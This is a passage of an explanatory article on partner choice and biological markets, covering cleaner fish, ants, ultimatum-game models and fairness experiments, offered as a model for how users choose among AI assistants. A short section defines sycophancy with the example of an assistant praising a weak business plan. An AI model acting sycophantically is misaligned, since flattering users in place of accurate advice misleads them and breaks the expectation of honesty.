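# Partner choice and biological markets as a model for users choosing among AI assistants

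## What are partner choice and biological markets?

Partner choice means choosing whom to cooperate with, and leaving a poor partner for a better one. Biologists use the idea to explain why animals, plants and microbes provide food, shelter or protection to others that are not their kin. A biological market is a setting in which organisms exchange goods or services and can choose among competing partners. Flowers compete for pollinators in such a market, and on some accounts early humans competed for companions to hunt and share food with.

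People now choose among AI systems in a way that looks similar. An assistant is an AI model that a company offers to users as a product for answering questions or carrying out tasks. The provider is the company that trains and offers the model. A user who is unhappy with one assistant can complain, cancel, or open another. In evolutionary theory, the freedom to switch partners can make organisms good partners even if they have no interest in each other's welfare. Whether users' choices also make assistants good partners depends a great deal on how partner choice works in nature and what conditions it needs.

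### Two answers to the puzzle of cooperation

Natural selection favours traits that lead animals to have more offspring than their rivals. An animal that gives food or effort to another and gets nothing back should therefore leave fewer descendants than animals that take and give nothing. Help between relatives is easier to explain, because a gene that leads an animal to help its sister has a fair chance of being in the sister too. Unrelated animals have no such connection. Noë (2016), in *How do biological markets compare to the markets of economics?*, treats helping as an investment without a guaranteed return, and so asks what makes a return likely enough.

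The older answer is partner control, which means keeping a given partner cooperative by rewarding or punishing it, without the option of replacing it. Robert Trivers proposed reciprocal altruism in 1971, and Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton gave reciprocity its best-known mathematical form ten years later. Suppose that a player who helps loses c and the partner gains b, with b larger than c. A single round is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by withholding help, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both helped. Now suppose that the same two players meet again with probability w after every round. A player using tit-for-tat starts by helping and then copies the partner's last move. Two such players each gain b − c per round over an expected 1/(1 − w) rounds, while a player who never helps gets b once from a tit-for-tat partner and nothing afterwards.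 Tit-for-tat therefore does better than never helping when (b − c)/(1 − w) is greater than b, which simplifies to wb > c and means that the partners must be likely enough to meet again.

Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, but Leimar and McNamara (2023) explain in *Game theory in biology* that it has a weakness. Among tit-for-tat players, a player who always helps does just as well, so unconditional helpers can become common by chance. More refined rules fix this, but the shortage of evidence from animals is harder to fix. In the laboratory, blue jays that faced Prisoner's Dilemma rewards did not learn to cooperate, though they did learn when cooperating brought greater rewards whatever the partner did. Leimar and McNamara also cite a review that found firm evidence of strict reciprocity in animal societies to be rare. They regard even the famous case of vampire bats,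 which regurgitate blood for hungry companions, as unsettled.

Partner choice is the newer answer, and it starts from the observation that few organisms are stuck with one partner. In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) explain that a cooperator whose partner cheats will cheat back under partner control, but will leave and start again with another partner under partner choice. The cheat loses the trade even if the partner who leaves doesn't care whether the cheat suffers, as when a fish flees a cleaner fish that bites it.

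Partner choice then depends on the outside option, meaning what a party can expect to get elsewhere if it refuses or leaves its present partner. A deal that would benefit both sides can still fail if one of them has a better option. *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) gives the example of a basket of cherries. The buyer and the farmer would both gain from the sale, but the buyer walks on if another stall has a better price or if the cherries are easy to pick for free.

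Partner choice and partner control overlap more than this contrast suggests. Losing a partner is harmful, so the threat of leaving also controls a partner's behavior. Hammerstein and Noë present partner choice as an extension of partner control rather than an alternative to it.

### From baboon alliances to a theory of markets

Noë arrived at the market idea around 1990 while studying alliances among adult male baboons. A male may have several possible allies and can play them off against each other, which a two-player game cannot represent. He and Hammerstein developed the idea into a general theory. *Biological markets* (Noë and Hammerstein, 1994) sets out this theory for mating, cooperation within a species and exchange between species. The traders fall into two classes, each with something the other needs. They cannot take the goods by force, and they do not fight members of their own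 class for access to partners, so they compete by outbidding, that is, offering more than their competitors do. Usually the scarcer class chooses and the more plentiful class has to bid. None of this requires thought. Noë points out that microbes have quite sophisticated ways of discriminating among partners even though they have no neurons.

The 1994 paper uses an invented example to move from two players to three. A snake, the "boa constructor", nests in the open desert. A "shadowbird" can lay its eggs in the same nest, where its fanned tail may shade the snake's eggs as well as its own. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird, and six with a long-tailed one. The bird gains six eggs if it gets a place in the nest and none if it is excluded. It loses the equivalent of one egg by growing a short tail and three by growing a long one, and it must grow the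 tail before it seeks a place.

If only one bird turns up, the snake does best to accept it whatever its tail, since four surviving eggs are better than two. So the bird grows the short tail and nets 5. If two short-tailed birds turn up, each has an even chance of the place and averages 6/2 − 1 = 2. But a bird that grows a long tail against a short-tailed rival is certain of the place and nets 3. Against a long-tailed rival it averages 0, where a short tail would leave it with −1. The long tail is better in both cases, so both birds grow one. The birds are then in a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other, averaging 0 when they could have had 2, while the snake raises six eggs instead of four.

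How far this applies to larger markets depends on how much choosers lose by comparing offers. In Noë and Hammerstein's main model, choosers bring something of fixed value x, and suppliers produce their own good with either low effort, which reduces their payoff by l, or high effort, which reduces it by h. If choosers can compare several offers without losing anything, low effort stays stable only up to about (x − l)/(x − h) suppliers per chooser. If x = 6, l = 1 and h = 3, the threshold is 5/3. At that ratio, a low-effort supplier has a three in five chance of a deal that nets 5, which is worth the same on average as a certain deal that nets 3. Above that ratio, the stable outcome is that suppliers make a high effort and choosers refuse anything less.

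If choosers instead meet suppliers one at a time and lose a lot with each refusal, a pattern in which choosers accept any offer and suppliers provide little is stable over a very wide range of supplier-to-chooser ratios. The better outcome is still possible once suppliers outnumber choosers, provided that choosers lose less by refusing an offer than the difference in value between a good offer and a poor one. But a population that has settled into the poor arrangement can stay there even when suppliers are plentiful, so the number of suppliers alone is not enough to tell how good a market is for choosers.

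The switching cost is what a chooser loses in time, effort or value by changing partner. Cooperation does not necessarily do best when this cost is zero. Noë and Hammerstein noted that easy switching also helps cheats, who can exploit one partner and move to the next before anyone retaliates. Leimar and McNamara mention models in which a switching cost counteracts this. Noë observes that switching costs may also be so high that neither side can move to a better partner. If cooperation is still worth something to both, they have to deal with each other, and partner control takes over again.

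In 1994 Noë and Hammerstein deliberately left cheating out of the model and wrote that the law of supply and demand sets the exchange rate. The theory loosened somewhat over the next two decades. By 2016 they thought the strict textbook version of that law was of little use in biology because it assumes enforceable contracts. Animals and plants have no courts to enforce them, so a trade lasts only if it serves each party's interest. They also conceded that theft and force, which the early models excluded, are common in real markets and belong in the theory.

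Partner choice is a form of social selection, which is natural selection driven by the social choices of other individuals. The best-known form is mate choice. Hammerstein and Noë remark that nobody would try to explain the peacock's train by locking one peacock and one peahen in a pen, since the train makes sense only where many males display and females are choosy. Baumard and colleagues draw a parallel with partner choice, where a widespread preference for reliable partners selects for dispositions that make individuals reliable, much as a preference for ornament selects for ornament. They argue that human fairness arose in this way. In mate choice, however, offspring can inherit both the preferred trait and the preference for it, so the two become genetically linked. Noë and Hammerstein point out that no such link can form when ants choose among plants.

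### Ants that guard their suppliers

Ants take part in such a market in nature. Many plants produce nectar away from their flowers, aphids excrete a sugary waste called honeydew, and the caterpillars of many blue butterflies and their relatives secrete droplets from a special gland. Ants collect all of these and protect the plants and insects that supply them. Noë and Hammerstein treat the suppliers as a single trader class that competes for guards. The caterpillar's gland is their best evidence that partner choice can shape a body, because the secretion takes resources to make and has no use except to reward ants. They add that species whose eggs lie in clusters close to the ants, where comparing is easy, secrete much more than species that live singly and farther away. The model predicts this difference, but species that differ in one habit usually differ in others too, which could also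 explain it.

Evidence from experiments on single caterpillars is more mixed. In *Strategic behaviour in an interspecific mutualism*, Leimar and Axén (1993) varied the number of ants that could reach a caterpillar of the common blue. Secretion rose with the number of ants attending and then levelled off. After a simulated attack, the caterpillar produced more droplets per attending ant. The response to attack fits a market well, since a caterpillar in greater need of protection offers more in return. The response to ant numbers fits less well, because one would expect secretion to fall once ants are abundant. Noë and Hammerstein describe such a fall in their account of the experiment, but Leimar and Axén report only a levelling off in their own summary.

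*Balancing between mutualism and exploitation* (Offenberg, 2001) tested the effect of an outside option. A colony of about 500 black garden ants lived next to bean plants infested with black bean aphids, and the experiment varied whether the ants also had honey. Without honey, an average of 125 ants tended the aphids. With honey, the number dropped to 14, and the ants carried home more than eight times the weight of aphids to eat. Honey replaced the sugar the aphids had supplied, so the aphids were worth more to the ants as prey than as a source of sugar. Extra insect prey made no significant difference. The main experiment used one colony, though a second nest showed the same pattern. The experiment covers only the choosers' side of a market, because it lasted days and the aphids had no time to evolve a better offer.

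Outside options can also change the terms for individuals who stay in their group. Grinsted and Field (2017), in *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps*, made more nesting spots and potential nest partners available across whole subpopulations of wild wasps. Subordinate females, who work for a dominant breeder in exchange for a place in her group, then put less effort into foraging. Because subordinates had more alternatives, dominants had to accept less help in exchange for the same place in the group.

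It can be hard to find out what choosers base their choices on. Pålsson, Porcel and colleagues (2020), in *Aphid-infested beans divert ant attendance from the rosy apple aphid*, let ants choose between aphids on a bean plant and aphids of another species on a small apple tree. By the end of the day, ants attended 60% of the bean colonies and 6.6% of the apple colonies. Yet when the researchers offered the ants imitations of the two aphids' honeydew, the ants did not prefer either. The researchers suggest that distance from the nest, the size of the aphid colony or the bean's own nectar may explain the choice. So even a strong and consistent preference does not necessarily reflect the quality of the product.

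### Foragers who move camp

Among humans, the clearest everyday form of partner choice is walking away. Many of the Hadza of northern Tanzania have lived by hunting and gathering, and the membership of their camps changes constantly. Baumard and colleagues quote the anthropologist James Woodburn, who wrote that "it is so easy to move away" that one party to a dispute will probably do so soon, often without admitting there is a dispute. They cite a similar account of the Inuit, in which a person who disliked others in the band might pitch his tent at the far end of the camp or join another settlement.

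The limits on moving between groups matter as much to the theory as the freedom to move. Christoph von Fürer-Haimendorf, who studied the Chenchu of southern India, reported that a man could usually turn to two or three other groups. A man known for selfish or aggressive behaviour might find that none would keep him for long. Leaving gives such a man only a few fresh starts, and his neighbours' freedom to refuse him disciplines him.

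Baumard and colleagues take these reports as a sign that our ancestors lived under conditions in which social selection could work. That seems reasonable, but it infers ancient conditions from recent peoples. The reports also don't separate the effect of partner choice from that of other pressures. Fürer-Haimendorf credited public opinion, which was strong because a Chenchu who fell out with his group had few other people to live among.

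### The terms on the AI side

With AI assistants, users are the choosers and providers compete to supply them. Users can influence the product by leaving, but their preferences also shape it through preference training and A/B tests. In preference training, a provider adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it produces answers that people prefer, or that a second model, trained to predict people's ratings, scores highly. In an A/B test, a provider randomly gives each user one of two versions and uses their behaviour to decide which to keep. Users can take part in a test without knowing that a choice is being made.

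Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, by agreeing, flattering or validating, rather than giving them accurate information or good advice. An assistant that praises a weak business plan is sycophantic, and the plan's author may well be pleased with the praise.

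## How can competition to be chosen as a partner produce fairness?

The freedom to leave explains why a partner offers something in return, but not how much, which is what most disputes about fairness concern. Baumard and colleagues consider a deal fair when it is impartial, meaning that people who contribute equally get equal shares and people who contribute more get proportionately more. They think natural selection gave humans a preference for such deals because people who offered less than others lost their partners, while those who offered more let their partners exploit them.

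In their view, partner control alone can't explain this preference. Two partners who have no one else to work with both gain from almost any deal, even one that gives 95% of the proceeds to one of them, because the alternative is nothing. The folk theorem, a general result in game theory, shows that many divisions can be stable between players who meet repeatedly. The division they settle on then probably depends on power. If the stronger partner can commit to a lopsided split, the weaker one does best to accept it, however much work each has put in.

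Outside options narrow the range of divisions that both partners would accept. Suppose that a joint project needs three units of effort from Ann and one from Bob. Ann could instead take a role like Bob's in three other projects, so she should refuse unless she gets at least three times what Bob gets. A talented person also has better alternatives, because she makes every partnership she joins more productive, so she can hold out for more. Being able to bully one partner matters much less, because that partner can go elsewhere. The argument depends heavily on Ann being able to take Bob's role.

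### An ultimatum game with an exit

The ultimatum game is a standard way to study how people divide a gain. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this should offer almost nothing.

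Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard changed one rule in a model they published in 2011. *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2015) explains that, under the new rule, a responder who refuses an offer plays the same game with a new partner, and the proposer is chosen at random.

Let the whole pie be worth 1, and let x be the share that proposers usually offer. A responder who refuses and leaves is equally likely to be the responder in the next meeting, and receive x, or the proposer, and keep 1 − x. The next meeting is therefore worth ½x + ½(1 − x) = ½ on average, whatever the usual offer is. If a fraction d of that value is left after the switching cost, refusing is worth d/2.

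The responder accepts any offer of at least d/2 and refuses anything lower. The proposer gains nothing by offering more than d/2 and would lose by offering less, since the responder would refuse and the proposer would get a new start worth only d/2 instead of a share of 1 − d/2. So the equilibrium offer is d/2. At d = 0.9 the responder gets 0.45 of the pie, and at d = 0.1 only 0.05. At d = 0 the exit is worthless, and the game becomes the ordinary ultimatum game. The proposer's share exceeds the responder's by (1 − d/2) − d/2 = 1 − d, which is the part of the value that switching destroys.

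The individuals in André and Baumard's model don't care about fairness, yet the game itself leads them to an equal split. Earlier models of bargaining and animal dominance also included outside options, but the value of those options was an assumption. Those models could explain why a dominant animal leaves something for a subordinate, though not why it would leave half.

### When responders never get to propose

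The equal split depends heavily on roles being random. Suppose responders always remain responders. Their next meeting is then worth x rather than ½, or dx after the switching cost. A responder will therefore accept dx, and a proposer who realises this will offer dx instead of x. Once other proposers do the same, the responder's alternative is worth only d times dx, and the offer can fall again. With d = 0.9, an offer that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.45, then to 0.405, and to about 0.17 after ten such steps, and the only value at which it can settle is zero.

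Even when a responder loses little by switching, as at d = 0.99, the offer still falls to zero, though in more steps. Having many proposers isn't enough either if a responder meets them one at a time and each proposer expects the others to offer as little as it does. Similarly, the poor arrangement in Noë and Hammerstein's market model could persist despite plentiful suppliers when choosers lost a lot by comparing them.

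The responder does well when proposers have to bid for the same responder at the same time. If the responder takes the better of two offers and the losing proposer gets nothing, an offer of 0.30 loses to one of 0.31, and the proposers keep outbidding each other until the responder gets nearly the whole pie. In a commentary on Baumard and colleagues' article, the psychologist Peter DeScioli cites ultimatum game experiments consistent with this, in which competition among proposers raised offers and competition among responders lowered them.

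Users of AI assistants have a fixed role, because a user who leaves one provider doesn't become a provider. The argument for an equal split therefore doesn't apply to them. Any benefit users get from choice has to come from providers competing with each other and from users being able to compare their offers.

Debove, André and Baumard (2015), in *Partner choice creates fairness in humans*, tested how outside options affect fairness. They wanted to explain why, in earlier experiments on dividing money, people who competed to be chosen became either over-generous or over-selfish and seldom settled on equal shares. Their behavioural experiment, simulations and mathematical model supported the conclusion that partner choice leads to equal splits only when both sides have equal outside options. If so, we should expect over-generosity and over-selfishness when one side has better alternatives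 than the other.

Real people rarely fit either of the two extreme cases. A physically strong person, for instance, is more likely to dictate terms in every encounter. This seems to threaten the explanation, since strong people would have better prospects everywhere. Debove and colleagues therefore modelled a population of strong and weak individuals. In the harshest version, a strong individual always proposes when paired with a weak one, while two individuals of equal strength are equally likely to propose.

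The weak still get close to half if they lose little by switching partners. Let w be the share of weak individuals in the population, x the offer that the strong make to the weak, and d the fraction of value that remains after switching. A weak individual who refuses an offer will next meet another weak one with probability w, which is worth ½ on average, or a strong one with probability 1 − w, which is worth x. The strong have to match the value of refusing, so x = d[w/2 + (1 − w)x], which gives x = (dw/2)/(1 − d(1 − w)). With equal numbers of strong and weak, the weak get 0.41 of the pie at d = 0.9 and 0.49 at d = 0.99. If only one individual in twenty is weak, these shares are 0.16 and 0.42, so when weak partners are rare, the weak get close to half only if switching loses very little value.

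In the simulations, nearly equal splits evolved even when 5% of the population was weak, and even in populations of only 50. Debove and colleagues say this result depends on three conditions. First, the strong must not be able to force others into a partnership or stop the weak from cooperating among themselves. Second, two weak individuals must be able to produce as much as a mixed pair, which they think is more often true of humans than of other animals. Third, individuals must be able to move between roles, whereas in most biological markets each trader belongs to a fixed class. The weak do well because they can cooperate with each other instead of with the strong, but flowers can't pollinate each other, so they have no alternative to pollinators.

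### Unequal contributions

Equal shares are only part of what people mean by fairness. Most also think that someone who does twice the work should get more. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, simulated 500 individuals to test whether partner choice would produce this pattern too. Each individual had a productivity of 1 or 2, assigned at random at birth and kept for life. Two individuals working together produced the sum of their productivities in each unit of time.

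Unpaired individuals met at an encounter rate β, and working pairs broke up at a split rate τ. At each meeting, one of the two, chosen at random, set the division. The other knew what share the first gave to individuals of each type, and could accept or walk away. Genes determined both the shares individuals gave and the smallest shares they would accept. At the end of each generation, individuals had offspring in proportion to the resources they had gathered. Everyone in the first generation gave nothing and accepted anything, so fairness was not built in at the start.

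The ratio β/τ determines how much an individual loses by refusing an offer. When it is high, partnerships are long and a new partner is quick to find, so it makes sense to wait for a good offer. When it is low, an individual that refuses spends a long time alone for the sake of a short partnership. With a high ratio, less productive individuals evolved to give 66% of the joint product to more productive partners, who gave them 33% when the roles were reversed. Two individuals of the same type split equally. With a low ratio, whoever set the division kept most of the product for thousands of generations, even when that individual was the less productive of the two.

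These percentages follow from what each type could get elsewhere. Two highly productive individuals make 4 units together, an average of 2 each, so a highly productive individual needs at least 2 to be willing to work with a less productive partner. Two less productive individuals average 1 each. A mixed pair makes 3, just enough to give the more productive partner 2 and the less productive partner 1. Neither can get more by refusing and looking for another partner, so they split the 3 units in proportion to what each contributes.

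The match between options and contributions is so exact partly because production is additive. If synergy let a mixed pair make 4 units, there would be a unit left over, and it would be harder to say who contributed it. The result held under some other changes. In a second set of simulations, productivities varied continuously between 1 and 2, and small neural networks turned the two partners' productivities into offers and demands. Natural selection acted on the networks' connections, and individuals still evolved to ask for what they contributed. The same happened when partners differed in the time they invested instead of their productivity.

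A larger simplification is that all the simulated individuals know each other's record of sharing, and the record is always accurate. Debove and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model how these reputations form. If individuals could fake a good record, or if observers misread it, being able to switch partners easily would help choosers much less.

### Why generosity does not escalate without limit

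If being chosen is so valuable, offers might keep rising well past the fair share. Daniel Fessler and Colin Holbrook, two anthropologists who also commented on the article by Baumard and colleagues, expect something similar. In their view, candidates will compete by accepting less and helping more when cooperative ventures have too few places for everyone who wants to join, and will help less when places are plentiful. They therefore expect moral conduct to shift with supply and demand, and they think Baumard and colleagues make it look too constant.

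Debove and colleagues answer the worry about escalation by pointing out that the individuals in their model need to attract partners but also to avoid giving away more than they have to. A less productive individual could attract a productive partner by offering 80% of the product instead of 66%, but it would then keep only 0.6 units, when it could average 1 with someone like itself. Its own outside option therefore limits how much it will offer, while its partner's outside option sets the minimum the partner will accept.

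That ceiling applies when people divide a product of fixed size. Runaway cooperation is a harder case because individuals also choose how much to invest in each other. Félix Geoffroy, Baumard and André analysed it in *Why cooperation is not running away* (2019). As a simple example, suppose that an individual who invests x gives its partner a benefit of x and loses x²/2 itself. If both partners invest x, each gets x − x²/2, which peaks at 0.5 when x = 1 and falls back to zero at x = 2.

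If switching partners is free and everyone prefers the partner who invests most, a population where everyone invests 1 won't stay there. Someone who invests 1.1 will find partners more easily, then someone who invests 1.2 will, and so on. Geoffroy, Baumard and André show that in the extreme case, individuals end up investing so much that they do no better than if they had never cooperated. Similarly, once all the shadowbirds in Noë and Hammerstein's example had grown long tails, their average payoff was zero.

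The outcome changes if individuals demand more of their partners when they invest more themselves. Those who invest 1.5 then accept only partners who do the same, and get 0.375 each. Those who invest 1 can no longer attract such partners, but they can pair with each other and get 0.5 each. If they can find each other, they leave more offspring, and investment falls back. Individuals are then competing to form the best partnerships rather than to outbid everyone else. As the switching cost approaches zero, investment approaches the level that is best for both partners.

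This solution, too, works for individuals who choose each other from the same pool. In a two-class market, a supplier can't escape a bidding war by pairing with another supplier. Escalation in such a market may benefit the choosers if the suppliers compete on something the choosers need. Otherwise, it may be a waste for both sides.

### Generous partners and able partners

A good partner is willing to share and has something worth sharing, but the two often conflict. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) ran an online experiment in which people divided money with a stranger who had no say. Some had $2.50 and others had $0.50, and each could give away either half or a fifth. Other participants then saw what two of these people had done and chose one as the giver for their own round.

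One choice was between a rich, stingy partner, who had given $0.50, and a poor, fair one, who had given $0.25. When there was only a 10% chance that rich and poor would swap places before the next round, the stingy partner was worth more on average, at $0.46 against $0.35. Still, 49 of the 86 choosers who had a preference (57%) took the fair one. That is not significantly different from an even split, but it is far more than one would expect if people only wanted the most money. When the chance of a swap was 50%, the fair partner was worth more, and 86% chose that partner.

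Choosers had good reason to treat sharing as a stable trait, since about nine in ten givers shared the same proportion in both rounds. Their preference for a fair partner who would pay less is harder to explain. Raihani and Barclay suggest that choosers may have wanted to punish stinginess, possibly believing that a rejected partner would not play again. They consider a simple miscalculation unlikely, since the choosers' preferences followed the expected payments in the other conditions.

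Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues, in *Signaling Benefits of Partner Choice Decisions* (2022), propose that choosing a generous partner makes the chooser look good. In their model, someone who means to cheat should always choose the partner who is able to give more, because the cheat will get only one round out of either. Someone who means to cooperate may prefer a more willing partner if that partnership will last longer. Suppose helping uses up 1 unit per round, and the able partner gives 5 and the willing partner gives 3. A cooperator then nets 4 per round with the able partner and 2 with the willing one, and should choose the willing partner if that relationship is likely to last more than twice as long. Only cooperators have a reason to make this choice, so other people can treat it as evidence that the chooser means to cooperate.

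In their first experiment, 87 students made a hypothetical choice between a rich partner who had given $50 out of $250 and a generous one who had given $25 out of $50, and 66% chose the rich partner. The students then chose between two people who had already faced the same decision, and 68% preferred the person who had picked the generous partner. A second study with real money gave almost the same results, 69% and 72%. Even among the students who had picked the rich partner themselves, two thirds preferred someone who had picked the generous one.

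The two sets of experiments used the same proportions of wealth and sharing, yet most choosers took the fair partner in one and the rich partner in the other. One likely reason is that the chance of a swap in Raihani and Barclay's design narrowed the gap in expected payment. Dhaliwal and colleagues also found that people may praise generosity in partners, and reward others for valuing it, while choosing wealthy partners for themselves. People's stated preferences are therefore weak evidence of whom they will choose.

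How much people value generosity also depends on who else is available. Hedrih (2026), in *People prefer generous partners over wealthy ones, unless wealth is highly unequal*, reports on two studies by Yuta Kawamura and Pat Barclay. In the first, 350 people saw how 20 potential partners had shared money. One group saw partners who each had about $150 and gave away between 3% and 56% of it. The other group saw partners who each gave away about 30% of sums between $16 and $280. The dollar amounts given were the same in both groups. Participants could then look up one fact about a new partner, and 82% of the first group asked about generosity, compared with 55% of the second.

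A second study with 600 people added a group that saw no information about earlier sharing. In this group, 87% asked about generosity, compared with 90% of people who had seen generosity vary and 61% of those who had seen wealth vary. So people seem to start out interested in generosity and lose some of that interest when partners differ a lot in wealth. The studies used hypothetical scenarios and measured what people wanted to know rather than whom they chose.

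Partner choice can also leave the less attractive partners worse off. Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023), in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, gave 336 people high or low endowments and made their contributions more or less productive. Being able to choose partners increased cooperation. But people with both advantages mostly chose each other, the rest were left with less valuable partners, and the initial inequality grew. This agrees with the models, in which individuals with better options get more. A market can therefore reward each participant's contribution and still increase the inequality they started with.

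### Fairness and the market price

In his commentary on Baumard and colleagues, DeScioli doubts that a theory of outside options is a theory of fairness. He argues that if fair shares are whatever a competitive market produces, people should regard free markets as extremely fair. But people object when a shop raises the price of snow shovels after a snowstorm, and there was an outcry when hotels raised their prices after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He adds that the model's most direct prediction is that people's judgements of fairness will vary with how hard it is to switch partners, and that Baumard and colleagues offered no evidence for this.

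DeScioli gives the example of three people who find treasure in a cave, where it takes two to carry a chest. Annie and Betty together can carry $8 million, Annie and Cathy $6 million, and Betty and Cathy $4 million. In the stable division, Annie gets $5 million, Betty $3 million and Cathy $1 million if they are in the pair that forms. DeScioli asks whether it is fair that Annie gets five times as much as Cathy, and that their split depends on what Betty can do.

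DeScioli's example supports the theory better than he suggests. Each pair's total is the sum of fixed individual amounts, 5 for Annie, 3 for Betty and 1 for Cathy, so the market gives each of them exactly what she contributes. DeScioli says that Cathy would get better terms from Annie if Betty were stronger, but by his own formula she would still get 1. His point does hold if Betty and Cathy work unusually well together and can carry 6 between them instead of 4. Annie and Cathy then split their 6 as 4 and 2, although neither has changed what she brings to their partnership. The split now reflects their outside options and no longer matches their contributions, so it is much less clear that people would call it fair.

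One way to meet the objection is to place the bargaining in the evolutionary past, as Debove and colleagues do in their 2017 paper. On this view, natural selection favoured people who shared in proportion to contribution, because over many generations they did best in the market for partners. Humans therefore inherited a preference for proportional shares, which they apply without working out anyone's outside options. A snowstorm raises what a shovel can sell for but not what the shopkeeper has put into it, so someone with this preference would resent the higher price. People can still consciously bargain over their options, but Debove and colleagues don't count that as part of the sense of fairness.

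This is a reasonable answer to the shovel example, but it makes the theory harder to test. If the preference no longer follows present options, DeScioli's most direct test doesn't test the theory. The case then depends more on whether our ancestors could switch partners easily and had roughly equal options, which is much harder to find out. Debove and colleagues also accept that such a preference could have arisen through culture, since the same mathematics fits both biological and cultural evolution.

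Equal sharing can also arise without partner choice. DeScioli notes that John Nash derived an equal split for two bargainers with no outside option, and that an even division can be stable simply because it is conspicuous. In Torsell's model, presented in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, people who dislike unequal outcomes displace purely selfish ones without any choice of partner, because of how the two types learn to bargain over repeated rounds. But the model covers only equal sharing, not shares in proportion to contribution, so the partner-choice account has an advantage where contributions differ.

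*Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* uses relational mobility, a measure of how freely people in a society can choose and leave their relationships. If partner choice makes people cooperative, they should be more helpful and trusting where mobility is high, but the comparison gave little support to this. This counts more against the idea that freedom to leave improves conduct today than against the evolutionary account of where fairness came from. Prosocial behaviour in general is not the same as fair division, and an inherited preference for fairness could be equally strong everywhere even if mobility now differs between societies.

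## When does choice reward good partners rather than attractive ones?

In most of the models above, choosers know how a prospective partner shares. Real choosers rely on what they can see, hear or feel, and a partner may be able to improve those impressions without treating the chooser any better. Choice then rewards appeal, meaning whatever gets a partner chosen apart from the benefit it brings. Cleaner fish are a good case for separating the two, because a cleaner can help a client, harm it or simply please it, and biologists can usually see which it is doing.

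### Parasites and mucus

The cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus* is a small reef fish that keeps a fixed territory, called a cleaning station, where other fish, called clients, come to have parasites removed. According to *Long-Term Effects of the Cleaner Fish Labroides dimidiatus on Coral Reef Fish*, one cleaner inspects an average of 2,297 clients a day and eats 1,218 parasites. Some clients come back up to 144 times a day. But cleaners would rather eat the mucus that protects a client's skin. A client often jolts when a cleaner takes mucus, and biologists count these jolts to measure cheating.

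Most clients don't eat fish and have no other way of exploiting a cleaner, so they can't use anything like tit-for-tat, as Bshary and Grutter (2006) point out in *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*. Resident clients, whose small territories give them access to only one cleaning station, rely on partner control, and often chase a cleaner that bites them. Choosy clients range over several stations and rely on partner choice, usually leaving for another station after a bite. The same cleaners serve both kinds of client.

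When two clients arrive together, cleaners usually serve the choosy one first. The choosy client's outside options could explain this, but choosy clients are also often larger and may carry more parasites, so cleaners might just prefer the better meal. Bshary and Grutter (2002), in *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force in the payoff*, removed this difference by replacing the clients with two plastic plates that held equal amounts of prawn. If a cleaner started on the "resident" plate, the researchers pulled the "choosy" plate away, but the resident plate always stayed until the cleaner got to it. A cleaner could eat from both plates only by starting with the choosy one.

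The 12 cleaners had no clear preference in the first five trials, but in the next five, 10 of them mostly went to the choosy plate first. The next day the researchers swapped the roles of the plates. After another five trials without a clear preference, 11 of the 12 favoured the new choosy plate.

The cleaners did not need to understand competition to do this. Bshary and Grutter mention that they would make the same choices by following a simple feeding rule, such as avoiding the plate they emptied last. A client that leaves when it has to wait trains the cleaner to serve it sooner. The experiment covers only who gets served first. The evidence on biting comes from field studies by Bshary and others, in which choosy clients tended to get longer inspections and fewer cheating bites.

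### Clients that watch

A client that leaves after a bite has already lost some mucus. It would do better to see how a cleaner treats others before going near it. Bshary and Grutter tested whether clients do this by placing a client between two cleaners behind one-way mirrors. Each cleaner had a model of a client fish, but only one model had mashed prawn on it. The cleaner with the prawn spent an average of 250 seconds at its model, and the other cleaner spent 20 seconds. Clients spent significantly more than half of their time near the busier cleaner, in two runs a year apart with 14 clients each. However, the other cleaner was mostly inactive rather than cheating, and the models could not jolt as bitten clients often do.

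A second experiment tested whether cleaners behave better when good behaviour gives them access to another client. Each plate held two fish flakes and two pieces of prawn, which cleaners prefer, so eating prawn stood for biting off mucus. Any bite of prawn ended the meal on that plate. For 12 of the cleaners, it also removed a second plate waiting nearby, as if a watching client had seen the bite and left. If such a cleaner ate the two flakes and a piece of prawn from the first plate, it got three items in all. If it ate only the flakes and moved to the second plate, it could get four flakes and one piece of prawn in all.

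These cleaners ate only flakes from the first plate in a median of 7 out of 20 trials. For another 12 cleaners, whose second plate stayed regardless of what they did, the median was 1.5. So the first group learned to hold back, but most of them still took the prawn in most trials.

Ana Pinto and colleagues repeated the test with live fish in 2011. According to Practical Fishkeeping's *Cleaners perform better in front of an audience*, they filmed cleaners serving a client for ten minutes at a time, with another client in view in half of the trials. The client being served jolted less often when there was an onlooker. The cleaners adjusted at once, without training, although Scientific American's *Good cleaners* notes that wild-caught fish may already have learned this on the reef.

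Pinto and colleagues also studied which cue onlookers use. Across ten pairs of a cleaner and a parasitized client, onlookers spent less time near the pairs in which the client jolted a lot. They seemed to respond to the number of jolts rather than the number per minute of cleaning. Clients that got more cleaning also jolted more, so this cue, though closely tied to cheating, could lead an onlooker to avoid a cleaner partly because it had worked longer.

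Not all cleaners are this strategic. In a four-month project in 2009, Bshary's group failed to reproduce its published results with plates, so cleaners' responses to choice may depend on where they live or what they have experienced.

### Keeping clients by touch

Cleaners also stroke their clients. Bshary and Würth (2001), in *Cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus manipulate client reef fish by providing tactile stimulation*, describe how a cleaner hovers above a client and touches it around the back fin with its own fins. Its mouth points away from the client, so it can't be removing parasites. Clients often stop swimming and drift. Clients also seek out an automatically turning brush and behave towards it much as they do towards a cleaner.

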